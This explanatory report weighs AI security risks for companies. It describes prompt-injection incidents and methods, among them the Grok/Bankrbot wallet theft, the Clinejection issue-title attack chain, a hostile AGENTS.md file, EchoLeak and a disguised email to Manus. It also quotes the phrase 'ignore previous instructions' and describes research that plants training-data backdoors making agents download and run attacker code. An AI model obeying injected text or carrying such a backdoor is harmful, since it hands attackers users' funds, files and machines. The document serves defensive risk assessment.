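In May 2026 an attacker used prompt injection to take cryptocurrency from a wallet belonging to Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. A second agent, Bankrbot, could operate the wallet. According to AMBCrypto, a digital membership token had reportedly unlocked Bankrbot's ability to make transfers. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) records that the attacker then posted a message in Morse code on X. Grok decoded it, and Bankrbot treated Grok's reply as a command and sent the attacker 3 billion DRB tokens, worth $150,000 to $200,000.

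The attacker needed no password or key for either wallet. The security firm Zealynx reports that an earlier version of Bankrbot ignored transfer requests in Grok's replies, but that its developers removed this safeguard before launch. About 80% of the funds came back after holders of the token identified the attacker, according to Giskard (2026), which sells security tests for AI agents. If that share applies to the funds' original value, the final loss was about $30,000 to $40,000.

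The second case concerns Cline, a coding assistant. Its developers used an AI agent to sort the problem reports that anyone with a GitHub account could submit, and copied the title of each report straight into the agent's prompt. In *Clinejection* (2026), the security researcher Adnan Khan describes how an attacker could exploit this between 21 December 2025 and 9 February 2026:

1. The attacker submits a report whose title tells the agent to install a package.
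2. The agent installs it, which runs the attacker's code on the system that sorts reports.
3. That code tampers with stored files that Cline's release system later reuses.
4. The release system loads those files and gives up the tokens for publishing new versions of Cline.

According to the AI Incident Database, Khan tested this on a copy of Cline's repository. Someone else then attacked the real repository. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, a reconstruction of the attack, identifies a report whose title the attacker had copied from Khan's public proof of concept. In *Post-mortem*, Rizwan (2026) confirms on the company's behalf that an intruder used a stolen token to publish a tampered version of Cline on 17 February. The flaw had been closed eight days earlier, but the token still worked.

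Users downloaded the tampered version about 4,000 times in eight hours, according to The Hacker News (2026). The only change was that it installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, without asking. The intruder could have done far more damage with the stolen token by publishing a program that stole passwords, as the attackers behind the malicious LiteLLM packages did.

TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports a third case, in which the company Forever Security found a hostile instruction file in a customer's Downloads folder in 2026. The file was named AGENTS.md, and coding agents look for files with that name and follow the instructions in them. This one contained instructions to install malware and send out login tokens. Forever Security says it stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage, and it reproduced the method on OpenAI's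 Codex and on Claude Code.

This list is short for an attack that experts rank first. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* summarises the three leading incidents in OWASP's own review of the third quarter of 2026: OpenAI test agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face, self-spreading malware in software packages, and a Claude test agent that published a malicious package. The summary doesn't name prompt injection as the way in for any of them. But criminal attempts may increase. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing injection tools to use against agents.

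### Demonstrations on real products

Researchers have shown far more damaging attacks than criminals are known to have carried out. The best known is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public in June 2025 with a severity score of 9.3. According to Hive Security, an attacker could send an email containing hidden instructions, and the recipient didn't have to open it. When Copilot read the mailbox to prepare a summary, it would follow the instructions and send files from the company's storage to the attacker. EchoLeak is evidence that one email could be enough to steal a company's documents, but it doesn't show that a criminal has done so.

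In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) counts four research teams that demonstrated different attacks on AI agents within ten days in July 2026. One team used an attack called agent data injection, forging the author's name on a GitHub comment so that it seemed to come from a project's maintainer. Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI would then run the attacker's command if the programmer approved it. Approval offered limited protection because the agent's explanation of the command relied on the same false information.

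In October, Salt Labs emailed a disguised instruction to Manus, an agent that can work through a user's Gmail account. Manus had recognised an earlier, undisguised attempt as malicious, but this time it decoded the text, ran the code inside, and warned the user only afterwards. Its developers have since fixed the flaw. The researchers had tried several disguises before one worked, and a criminal with a free account could do the same. A test that tries each attack only once on each model would not measure the effect of repeated attempts.

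### What web scans cannot see

The web scans would probably have missed both confirmed attacks. The Bankrbot attacker wrote in Morse code on X, which Common Crawl mostly leaves out. The Cline attacker wrote in plain English on a public website, but the text read like a routine installation step and contained no phrase such as "ignore previous instructions". Scans that search for known phrases are best at finding careless attackers and people who don't mind being found.

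The scans don't cover email, shared documents or websites that require a login. They also miss pages that show an injection only to AI agents and a normal version to everyone else. Khodayari and colleagues therefore describe their count as a lower bound. They point out that customer support often happens on platforms that public archives miss, and support agents are the main targets of the commands and theft attempts they found.

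Attackers can also put instructions in the tools that agents use. Ox Security examined 542,207 software components between July and October 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*. They included "skills", which are files of instructions for doing a task, and MCP servers, which connect agents to outside tools. Ox found prompt injection or similar tampering in 26% of the skills and 22% of the MCP servers that it had flagged as suspicious. The proportion among all skills or servers must be lower, because these figures cover only the suspicious ones.

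Even a trusted supplier can send instructions to an agent. In December 2026 a developer reported that Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool had returned error messages containing requests for AI agents to send the user's login name and internet address, along with the agent's own instructions. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the company called this a measure against suspected automated abuse and promised to stop. Nobody has shown that an agent sent the data. The developer's checks suggest that the messages came from Alibaba's real servers, so a rule limiting agents to approved suppliers would not have blocked them.

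### What the success rates mean for a company

Two of the tests described above include recent commercial models, but their results are hard to compare. In Khodayari and colleagues' test, the two closed-source models followed five instructions in 800 trials, or 0.6%. Zscaler gave 26 models a payment tool and showed them the $3 licence scam. Four of them, or 15%, paid: two versions of Llama, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The 0.6% is a share of attempts, using texts that were mostly harmless and often crude, while the 15% is a share of models, using one scam designed for agents. Zscaler also set no spending limit, to see how far the scam could go.

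Context also affected the results when Zscaler tested the same 26 models on a fake copy of DeBank, a website for tracking cryptocurrency. None of the models trusted the fake when they could also see the real website. When they couldn't, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each trusted the fake in one of the set-ups. Developers have since released newer models, and these results don't show how well those models resist an attacker who keeps trying.

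The web figures allow a rough estimate for an agent that browses at random. At one affected page in 124,000, an agent that reads 100,000 pages a year would encounter, on average, fewer than one injection of any kind a year. Only about 1.3% of the affected pages contain commands or attempts to steal secrets, so it would encounter one of those about once a century. If it followed them 3.9% of the time, as the models did with plain text, it would carry out such an instruction about once in 2,500 years.

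The true risk is higher, because the scan missed many injections, the estimate leaves out payment scams, and scammers push their pages up the search results. But even if the estimate is 100 times too low, the corrected rate is one success in 25 years. Untargeted injections on the open web are therefore a minor threat to most companies compared with an attacker who chooses a target and writes to its agent directly.

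The example company's support agent is open to that. Suppose an attacker sends 200 different emails, each with a 1% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Sending copies of the same email would help the attacker much less, since a model that resists a text once will often resist it again. The company can find out how many people are trying this by checking its past emails for text written to the agent rather than to the staff, but not from a web scan.

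## What does the record of past attacks miss?

Even if one of those 200 emails to the example company's support agent succeeded, the attack might never appear in a public database. Many other attacks are just as hard to see, and this is the most serious objection to ranking threats by past attacks. A threat with few known incidents may be rare or well hidden. A team can still use the record if it considers how likely each kind of attack was to show up there. Years without a report are good evidence that an attack is rare if victims nearly always notice it, but almost no evidence if it leaves no trace.

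### How an attack reaches the record

For a successful attack to become public, someone has to attempt it, the attempt has to work, the victim has to notice, and somebody has to report it. The number of reports is therefore a product of four quantities:

reported count = attacks × success rate × detection rate × reporting rate

Suppose criminals try two attacks equally often across an industry, and both work 20% of the time. All the figures in the table are invented, and each rate is a share of what remained after the previous step.

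| | Misuse of stolen provider keys | Copying documents through an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks per year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Success rate | 20% | 20% |
| Detection rate | 50% | 10% |
| Reporting rate | 20% | 10% |
| Reported count | 20 | 2 |

Attackers misuse stolen keys 200 times a year and get agents to send them documents just as often, but the record contains ten times as many cases of key misuse. Victims of key theft often find out from the bill. A company whose agent has sent documents to a stranger may have no reason to investigate, and if it does find out, it may prefer to keep quiet.

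Real data also show how much a count depends on who is looking, so a threat without its own specialist observers will look rarer than it is. According to Garrity, 79 sources were each the first to report exploitation of at least one of the 495 flaws that VulnCheck listed in the first half of 2026. Patchstack and Wordfence, which assign CVE numbers to flaws in plugins for the website software WordPress, were first for 90 of them, while CISA was first for 19. The number of exploited flaws has risen sharply since 2024, and Garrity links this to Patchstack, Wordfence and a similar organisation assigning many more CVE numbers to WordPress plugins. Attackers may have been exploiting such plugins for years before that.

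Decoy servers partly avoid this problem because their owners log every attempted attack, including the failures. But these logs cover only the kinds of attack that decoys attract.

A team can also correct for the missing cases by dividing the reported count by its estimates of the detection and reporting rates. In the example, two reports divided by 10% and again by 10% give the true figure of 200 successful attacks. The correction is only as accurate as those estimates. If the detection rate could be as low as 1%, the number of successful attacks behind the same two reports could be as high as 2,000.

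A well-hidden attack can be missing from a vote of experts as well as from a count of incidents, because practitioners learn about attacks mostly from incidents that someone noticed and from demonstrations that researchers chose to do. Severity scores avoid this bias only because they don't estimate how often an attack happens.

### Testing the defence effect

In the formula, OWASP's defence effect means that attackers often try prompt injection but good defences keep their success rate low. The count would also be low if few attackers were interested, or if attacks succeeded and nobody noticed.

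These explanations predict different results in three kinds of data that a company, a model provider or a researcher could collect.

| Explanation | Attempts that defences block | Serious attempts on decoy agents | Successful attacks on undefended agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good defences | Many | Many | Many |
| Little interest from attackers | Few | Few | Few |
| Poor detection | Few, because filters miss them | Many | Many, mostly discovered in later audits |

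Blocked attempts would be the easiest to count, because companies that filter messages to their agents can log what they stop. If defences stop nine attacks in ten, the logs should contain about nine blocked attacks for every successful one. A decoy agent would take more work, because it would need a support inbox for an invented shop, the apparent ability to issue refunds and a complete log of what it read and did. Researchers would also have to advertise the inbox's address as a real shop would, so that attackers could find it.

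The evidence for the defence effect is mixed so far. The two best-documented thefts and break-ins of 2026 fit it, because both succeeded where a basic safeguard was missing. Bankrbot's developers had removed a rule against obeying Grok's replies, and Cline's had copied strangers' text into a prompt. But the web scans found few serious attempts, whether or not they would have worked. Some models fell for the $3 licence scam in Zscaler's tests, yet the scammers' wallet showed no payment of that amount. Defences can't fully explain that result, because some models had none that worked. Perhaps few agents with a payment tool ever reached the page.

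OWASP may be right, but the explanation would also apply to other threats. Companies spend heavily on preventing stolen passwords and server break-ins too, which stops attacks that would otherwise appear in the record. Adjusting the count for prompt injection alone would therefore exaggerate its importance relative to those threats.

The defence effect also justifies new spending for fewer companies than its place in the OWASP ranking suggests. If existing defences explain the low count, a company that has them should keep them but may gain little from buying more, because the count already reflects the risk it still faces. A company without them faces a higher risk than the count implies. The example company would need to know whether its refund agent has these defences before applying OWASP's argument to itself.

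### Why many feasible attacks never happen

Attackers may have little interest in an attack even if researchers can carry it out easily. Florêncio and Herley's *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) offers a similar explanation for why most ordinary internet users come to no apparent harm each year despite their insecure habits. Someone who attacks people in large numbers has to make a profit on average, so occasional successes aren't enough. Knowing the name of a customer's dog might sometimes get an attacker into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

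Herley (2016) argues in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that an attack is profitable only if its average gain, counting failures, is greater than its average cost. That cost includes finding suitable victims, breaking in and turning access into money.

Finding victims can be the hardest part of an attack. Suppose that one company in 10,000 is worth attacking (d = 1/10,000) and that an attacker breaks even if one attack in 20 succeeds (T = 1/20). To avoid losing money, the attacker must find a visible sign that is T/d = 500 times as common among the worthwhile targets as among the rest. By comparison, Herley calculates that a positive mammogram is only about 14.5 times as common among women with breast cancer as among those without it.

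The condition matters less for what Herley calls scalable attacks, which take hardly any more effort as the number of targets grows. An attacker can write one generic injection and email it to 100,000 support addresses. But mass attacks are easy to notice and attract competitors and defenders. An email tailored to one company's refund rules would be more likely to work, but the attacker would have to research each company separately.

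Turning access into money can also be hard. Banks can reverse most transfers, so a thief with a stolen bank password still needs someone to pass the money on in a form that can't be recalled. A refund obtained through a company's support agent often goes back to a card, which the company may be able to trace. But a thief can use or sell a stolen key to an AI model at once. This may be one reason attackers on exposed AI servers so often look for keys, while there are few confirmed cases of anyone robbing a company through its support agent.

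The argument doesn't cover spies, people with a grudge or researchers with a point to prove, because they don't need to make a profit. Unusually valuable targets can't rely on it much either. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* points out that fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth, so an attacker who must work on each victim separately will ignore nearly everyone and concentrate on those few. Such attackers would probably ignore a firm of 300 people, but they would not ignore a leading AI developer.

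### What zero incidents can show

A company can also learn from its own years without an incident, but less than it might expect. If incidents occur at random at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in t years is e^(−λt). Suppose the example company has run its support agent for two years without an incident. At 95% confidence, it can rule out only those rates that would have given it less than a 5% chance of a clean record. Solving e^(−2λ) = 0.05 gives λ ≈ 1.5, so the rate is probably below about 1.5 incidents a year, which could still mean one a year or one a century.

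This bound assumes that the company would have noticed every incident. If it notices only one in five, the bound rises fivefold, to 7.5 a year. In general, the bound is about 3 ÷ (detection rate × years).

To show that incidents happen less than once in ten years, a company would need 30 years without an incident and with perfect detection. Thirty companies could collect that evidence in one year by pooling their records, if they run similar systems and all report honestly. The strength of a lack of recorded attacks as evidence therefore depends on how many systems people have monitored and how well. Both vary greatly between the following attacks, which researchers take seriously but which rarely appear in the record.

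### Training data poisoning

Attackers poison training data by planting text meant to make the finished model misbehave. They usually aim to create a backdoor, which stays inactive until a particular trigger appears in the model's input.

Researchers used to assume that to poison a model, an attacker had to control a fixed share of its training data, such as 0.1%, which is an enormous amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text, each containing a trigger followed by gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, even though the largest had trained on more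 than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

A backdoor can do more harm than making a model produce gibberish. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted one that would let an attacker take over a user's computer. They trained models on poisoned text, then turned them into agents using only clean data. When a user's request included a file path containing the word "anthropic", the agent would issue a command to download and run a program from the attacker's address. The largest model did this at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of the test requests. It never did so on a standard set of ordinary requests, and it matched a clean model on tests of general ability.

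Hu and colleagues reached 92.7% by poisoning 0.1% of a corpus of 100 billion tokens, or 100 million tokens. That is about 240 times as many as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, so the two results together don't show that 250 documents can take over a computer. Hu and colleagues' attack still worked some of the time at 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount Souly and colleagues used.

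An attacker also has to get the text into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance of doing this through comments on public web pages. They simulated the comments instead of posting them:

1. About 3.4% of sampled pages had a comment section.
2. About 71.9% of planted comments survived when software extracted the text from a page.
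3. About 5.5% of those then passed the filters that developers use to remove poor text.

Multiplying the three gives about 0.13%, so an attacker who wanted 250 documents in the final data would have to try roughly 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages and think automated commenting could cover that many. They also found that having a model rewrite the training text, as some developers do, removed the gibberish poison, though about two-thirds of planted false claims survived.

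Evidence of data poisoning in the field is limited. OECD's *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026) describes a covert trade in planting false data and backdoors in Chinese models, but its summary is AI-generated. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning*, a security vendor's page, found no figure for how often poisoning happens in any survey or analyst's report it checked. The page still calls the threat "no longer theoretical", partly because researchers found malware in a popular model repository in May 2026. Such malware runs on the user's machine, which is a different attack from corrupting what a model learns.

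Souly and colleagues warn that normal tests can miss a backdoor, so a lack of reported attacks is very weak evidence that nobody has planted one. It is somewhat stronger evidence that nobody is using one on a large scale. In Hu and colleagues' design, each activation makes a machine contact the attacker's address, and thousands of such connections would probably attract attention. The example company can't inspect its providers' training data, but it can limit which commands its coding assistants may run and which addresses they may contact. It can do both without estimating how common poisoning is.

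### Theft of model weights

Once someone steals a model's weights, they have a full copy, and the owner can't stop them using it by setting a spending limit or cancelling a key. Past attacks are a poor guide to this risk because few organisations have weights worth millions, and an owner may not notice a theft that leaves the original in place. A government that stole a model would have good reasons to use it quietly, and the victim might hide the theft to protect its reputation.

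The bound from the previous calculation shows that a few developers' experience can prove little. Suppose ten developers had each gone three years without a known theft, for a total of 30 developer-years. With perfect detection and reporting, the upper bound on the theft rate would be about one per developer every ten years. If only one theft in five became known, the bound would rise to one every two years.

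Security tests can provide some of the missing evidence. In October 2026, Cathedral's agents entered Anthropic's business systems through suppliers' software, but Anthropic said they didn't reach model weights. This was one test of one company using one route, so it doesn't show what a government with more time could do. But it does measure how hard part of such an attack is, which we can't learn from an absence of recorded attacks.

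### Copying a model through queries

An attacker can also copy much of what a model can do without stealing its weights, by training another model on its answers. This is called distillation, and companies legitimately use it on their own models to make cheaper versions for customers.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. It counts more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Fortune (2026) discusses where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic is the source of the figures and has access to its own logs, but it competes with the companies it accuses and so has an interest in the claim.

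Finding no attacks is stronger evidence for copying than for poisoning, because every query passes through the provider's servers and is logged. A provider that checks those logs for copying has a good chance of finding a large campaign, but may still miss one. The accounts in Anthropic's case averaged about 670 exchanges each, which an enthusiastic customer could easily match, so Anthropic had to link the accounts to detect the campaign. If a provider has never tried to link accounts, finding no campaign is weak evidence that none took place.

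The example company does not offer its own specialised model to customers. A firm that does has reason, given the 2026 campaigns, to count model copying as an observed threat and to keep query logs long enough to detect it.

### How fast the record ages

Even a complete record would describe attackers as they used to be. If AI makes attacks cheaper, past counts will understate future ones. Suppose a type of attack doubles in frequency every year, with 10, 20 and 40 cases in the last three years. The average is about 23 a year, but there would be 80 cases in the coming year.

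Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) measures how quickly attackers' tools are improving. Epoch, a research group, combined the results of about 15 tests, most of which measure a model's ability to exploit known flaws. It found that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected organisations in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The 90% confidence interval is 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

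The evidence on finding new flaws is less clear. The number of serious flaws published by 21 organisations rose in May to 262% above its 2025 level, just after some companies began using Mythos Preview to check their software. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use, so the companies may simply have searched harder. In curl, a data-transfer program that other AI tools had already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already good at finding flaws, and that the main gain may be fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws matter.

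A complete attack takes more than one exploit. The British AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model improved significantly on multi-step simulated attacks. According to Epoch, Mythos Preview completed one of the institute's simulated networks in three of ten attempts, and no other model had done so.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* (2026) tells security chiefs that many of their metrics may be outdated and that the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in attacks has fallen to hours. However, VulnCheck's count of flaws exploited within a month of publication hardly changed in the first half of 2026. These findings can both be true, because the fastest attackers may have become much faster while the number of flaws exploited early stayed about the same.

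The flat count is also weak evidence about the period since June. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview for much of the first half of the year, and criminals take time to adopt new tools. Epoch AI expects that if such abilities became widely available, companies would have to patch much faster to avoid a large increase in successful attacks.

The July test of OpenAI and Cathedral's October test of Anthropic support the view that attackers' costs are falling, though neither was a criminal attack.

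Herley's condition suggests that lower costs could make a new kind of attack appear in the record suddenly. Suppose that AI cuts the cost of attacking each target by 90%. An attacker who needed one success in 20 to break even now needs one in 200. If one company in 10,000 is still worth attacking, the attacker needs a sign that is about 50 times as common among worthwhile targets as among other companies, instead of 500 times. An unprofitable attack may therefore become profitable within months. Defenders would get no warning from the record, because it would contain no attacks of this kind until then.

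Some parts of the record should therefore become outdated sooner than others. Attackers had already automated their attacks on exposed servers, so cheaper labour changes less there, although AI may shorten the time before they first exploit a flaw. AI will probably have a larger effect on attacks that used to require skilled work on each target, such as writing to one company's agent or combining several minor flaws. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks both reported that Mythos Preview could chain low-severity flaws into a serious attack. This is also a reason not to ignore minor flaws just because attackers rarely used them before.

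### When it makes sense to wait for attacks

Economists and computer scientists have studied when it is better to wait and see where attackers strike, though waiting may seem reckless if the record is incomplete and ageing.

Rainer Böhme and Tyler Moore's iterated weakest link model describes a defender who faces several threats but doesn't know which is cheapest for an attacker to carry out. In each round, the defender chooses what to protect, the attacker uses the cheapest attack that remains, and the defender learns from the result. *Monte Carlo methods to investigate how aggregated cyber* (2018) extends the model to cyber insurance, where companies can also learn from other companies' claims.

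Waiting can be rational in this model because protecting everything wastes money on points that nobody would have attacked. Suppose a company has four possible weak points, and each costs $20,000 to protect. Attackers will exploit two, one after the other, and then give up because the remaining two are too expensive to attack. Protecting all four in advance costs $80,000. If each attack costs the company $15,000, waiting costs $30,000 in losses and $40,000 in defences, or $70,000 in total.

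Small changes reverse the result. If each attack costs more than $20,000, the company does better to protect everything first. Protecting everything first is also better if adding a defence in a hurry costs 50% more than planning it, because waiting then costs $90,000. If the company knew in advance which two points attackers would choose, it could protect just those for $40,000. Waiting is most attractive when the defender is very unsure where attacks will come, each loss is modest, and late repairs cost little extra.

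In *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) prove a more general result. They represent a system as a network of steps that an attacker can take, such as moving from a web server to a database. The defender divides a fixed budget among the steps, and money spent on a step makes it more expensive for the attacker. After each attack, the defender sees which steps the attacker took and moves some of the budget to them from steps that attackers haven't used.

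Over enough attacks, the attacker's average profit against this defender comes close to the profit against the best fixed plan, even if the planner knew the whole system from the start. The gap is at most

B × √(ln n ÷ 2T) + B × (ln n + s) ÷ T

where B is the budget, n is the number of steps, T is the number of attacks, and s is an average of how much cost each unit of budget adds. For a system with 20 steps and s = 1, the gap is at most 79% of the budget after 10 attacks, 16% after 100, and 4% after 1,000.

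A defender who learns from attacks can do better than one who plans with the wrong idea of what attackers want. Suppose a system has ten equally exposed targets and only one is valuable to attackers. A planner who doesn't know which one will split the budget evenly and spend only a tenth of it on that target, while the defender who learns will identify the target from the first few attacks.

Barth and colleagues' method requires that the defender can see the attacks, that no single attack can be ruinous, and that the defender can move the budget without much loss. The first condition excludes a hidden backdoor, since the method spends nothing on a step until the defender has seen an attacker use it. The second excludes any attack after which there would be no next round. The third holds for staff who can switch tasks, but less well for a product that takes a year to redesign.

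A small company may also see too few attacks on some of its systems to learn from them. Its gateway may face enough attempts for the company to learn quickly, especially if it also uses evidence from decoys. Its support agent may face only one serious attack a year, so a guarantee that needs hundreds of observed attacks is of little use there. Barth and colleagues also advise defenders not to overreact to the latest attack, but to consider all past attacks and give older ones progressively less weight. This weighting suits an ageing record, but it can't account for attacks that nobody saw.

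The example company could reasonably wait and learn about small fraudulent refunds if it caps total refunds each day and checks the accounts, because it would notice the losses and survive them. It has much less reason to wait before protecting customers' records, because it might never notice that an agent had copied them, and the first case discovered could cost more than the company can afford.

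## What do AI security incidents cost?

The example company needs to know roughly how large its losses would be to tell which ones it could survive. Insurers and survey firms publish plenty of figures on ordinary cyber incidents, but few on attacks against AI systems, and some of the best-known "AI" figures measure something else. The company can still make a useful estimate by pricing each part of a loss separately.

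### The parts of a loss

Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026), an analysis of US insurance claims, gives typical amounts for most parts of a loss. The table compares them with the theft from Grok's cryptocurrency wallet in May 2026, one of the few attacks on an AI agent with a published loss.

| Part of the loss | What it covers | Median in US claims that include it | Theft from Grok's wallet |
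|---|---|---|---|
| Response | Investigating the attack and restoring data | $25,000 for incident response, $21,000 for restoring data | Unknown |
| Downtime | Income lost while systems are down | $90,000 | Unknown |
| Stolen money | Fraudulent payments | About $50,000 for email payment fraud | About $30,000 to $40,000, not counting what came back |
| Model bills | A thief's use of paid models | No separate figure | Unknown, but the attacker needed no key |
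| Legal costs | Lawsuits, penalties and fines | $22,000 | Unknown |
| Lost business | Customers who leave | Outside the data | Unknown |

The published figure for the Grok theft covers only one of the six parts of the cost. Someone also had to work out what had happened and repair Bankrbot, the agent that made the transfer. If that work cost as much as a typical incident response, it would have added more than 60% to the net loss. Different people may also have borne these costs, since Bankrbot's developers had to fix the agent but didn't own the stolen tokens.

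Response costs appear in almost 70% of the claims and make up about 29% of the losses. Downtime appears in only about 10% of claims but makes up 22% of the losses because it is expensive when it occurs.

### Why the average loss isn't the typical loss

Suppose ten companies each have one incident, with losses of $5,000, $10,000, $15,000, $20,000, $30,000, $40,000, $60,000, $120,000, $700,000 and $9 million. Together they lose $10 million, so the mean is $1 million. The median, halfway between the fifth and sixth losses, is $35,000. The mean is almost 29 times the median, and nine of the ten companies lose less than the mean. Without the $9 million loss, the mean would be about $111,000.

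Real losses have a similar distribution. Verizon and CyberAcuView, which pools insurers' data, analysed 69,683 claims for incidents between January 2019 and October 2025. Among claims with a recorded loss, the median was $83,000, a tenth were above $920,000 and 2.5% were above $5 million. The top 2.5% alone add at least $125,000 to the mean (0.025 × $5 million), which is more than the median claim. Verizon puts the mean in the seven figures, at least 12 times the median, but withholds the exact number so that AI tools don't pick it up and spread it.

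Verizon excludes claims on which the insurer paid or set aside nothing, so its median is probably higher than the median for all incidents. Its figures for the largest losses are probably too low, because they don't include damage to a company's reputation or amounts above a policy's limit.

The median also rose with company size, from about $38,000 for firms with annual revenue below $25 million to $96,000 for those between $25 million and $250 million and $283,000 for larger ones. If the example company has revenue of $40 million, $96,000 is the best starting point of the three.

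Incidents involving suppliers' software have an especially long tail of large losses. This category covers both malware and faulty updates, so it would include an attack like the one on LiteLLM. These incidents made up only 2% of claims, but their median was $252,666 and the worst 2.5% exceeded $100 million. These amounts include only what the policies would cover.

### What IBM's breach survey measures

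The most quoted figures come from IBM's annual Cost of a Data Breach report. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, collects the data by interviewing staff at organisations that have had a breach. The latest edition covers 602 organisations with breaches between March 2025 and February 2026 (IBM, 2026).

The next table compares its AI figures with those in IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025). The newer figures also come from IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) and Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), a law firm's summary. "Shadow AI" means AI tools that staff use without their employer's approval. In a model inversion attack, an attacker reconstructs private training data from a model's answers.

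| Measure | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost of any breach | $4.44 million | $4.99 million |
| Share reporting a breach of AI models or applications | 13% | 21% |
| Average cost of attacks on AI | $4.46 million | $5.89 million for prompt injection, $6.07 million for model inversion |
| Share reporting a shadow AI incident | 20% | 43% |
| Average cost with shadow AI | $4.63 million | $5.39 million |
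| Average cost when attackers used AI | $4.49 million | $6 million |

Every organisation in the sample had already had a breach, so the 21% doesn't measure how likely a company is to suffer an attack on its AI. The rise from 13% would be too large to attribute to chance if this were a random sample of the same size. But Ponemon recruits different organisations each year, and IBM's 2025 report says that its "sampling methods weren't scientific" and that nobody can calculate margins of error.

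An attack on an AI application also doesn't have to involve the model. In the 2026 edition, the most common causes were compromised connections, applications or plug-ins (27%) and misconfigured cloud services (27%). This agrees with the evidence from Langflow and LiteLLM that attackers mostly use ordinary weaknesses.

IBM's 2025 averages include only breaches with between 2,960 and 113,620 compromised records. This range keeps one enormous breach from skewing the average, but it also excludes the many small losses and the few huge ones, so the averages describe neither a typical breach nor the worst ones.

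IBM's 2025 average breach cost for the United States was $10.22 million, which would fall within the costliest 2.5% of Verizon's US claims. Different definitions partly explain the gap. IBM counts lost business, which insurance data mostly miss, and Verizon includes payment frauds in which nobody stole any data. But excluding lost business would lower IBM's global average by only $1.38 million, to $3.06 million. IBM also relies on interviewees' estimates and extrapolates some costs, and it thinks its sample leans towards organisations with mature security programmes.

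In the 2025 report, breaches cost $4.74 million at organisations with a lot of shadow AI and $4.07 million at those with little or none. This difference is the source of the widely repeated claim that shadow AI adds $670,000 to the cost of a breach. The same report also gives an added cost of $200,000, which compares breaches involving shadow AI with the average breach. Neither comparison shows that shadow AI caused the extra cost, because organisations whose staff use many unapproved tools may also be larger or keep their data in more places.

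In IBM's release, the $6 million figure is the average cost of a data breach in which attackers used AI. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) gives it as the average for data breaches in general. The figure also doesn't measure the cost of attacks on AI systems, since most of the breaches IBM counted involved deepfake impersonation or AI-enabled malware.

### How one answer can drive a survey

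IBM's average of $5.89 million is the closest figure to a published cost for prompt injection, the threat OWASP ranks first. Neither IBM's article nor Cybersecurity Dive (2026), which rounds the figure to $6 million, gives the number of companies behind it. The 2025 report allows a rough guess. In it, 13% of 600 organisations, or 78, had an AI incident, and 17% of those, or about 13, reported prompt injection. If the share was the same in 2026, the new average comes from about 21 companies. If one of them reported a $4 million loss as $40 million, the average would rise by $1.7 million.

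Florêncio and Herley warn that one or two answers can determine a cybercrime survey's whole estimate. The problem is worse when researchers scale up the results to a country. If a survey of 1,000 companies represents a million, each answer counts 1,000 times, so one company that wrongly reports a loss of $5 million adds $5 billion to the national total.

Errors of this kind don't cancel out. A company that forgets a $20,000 loss lowers the total by at most $20,000, because nobody can report a loss below zero. But there is no limit to how much a company can exaggerate a loss. A larger sample helps less than one might expect, since it is also more likely to include an enormous loss or mistake. A survey firm could let readers judge the problem by publishing the median, the number of answers and the average without the largest answer.

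### What insurers have paid

Insurers check claims before they pay, so their data should contain fewer invented losses. But each insurer has different customers, so their averages differ. The figures for the insurer Coalition come from Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026), and those for Chubb, another insurer, come from Insurance Journal's *Chubb* (2026). The other figures come from Resilience's *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026) and NetDiligence's *Cyber Claims Study*, which pools claims from several sources.

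| Data | Customers | Period | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition | More than 100,000 policyholders in five countries | 2025 | $116,000, down 19% in a year |
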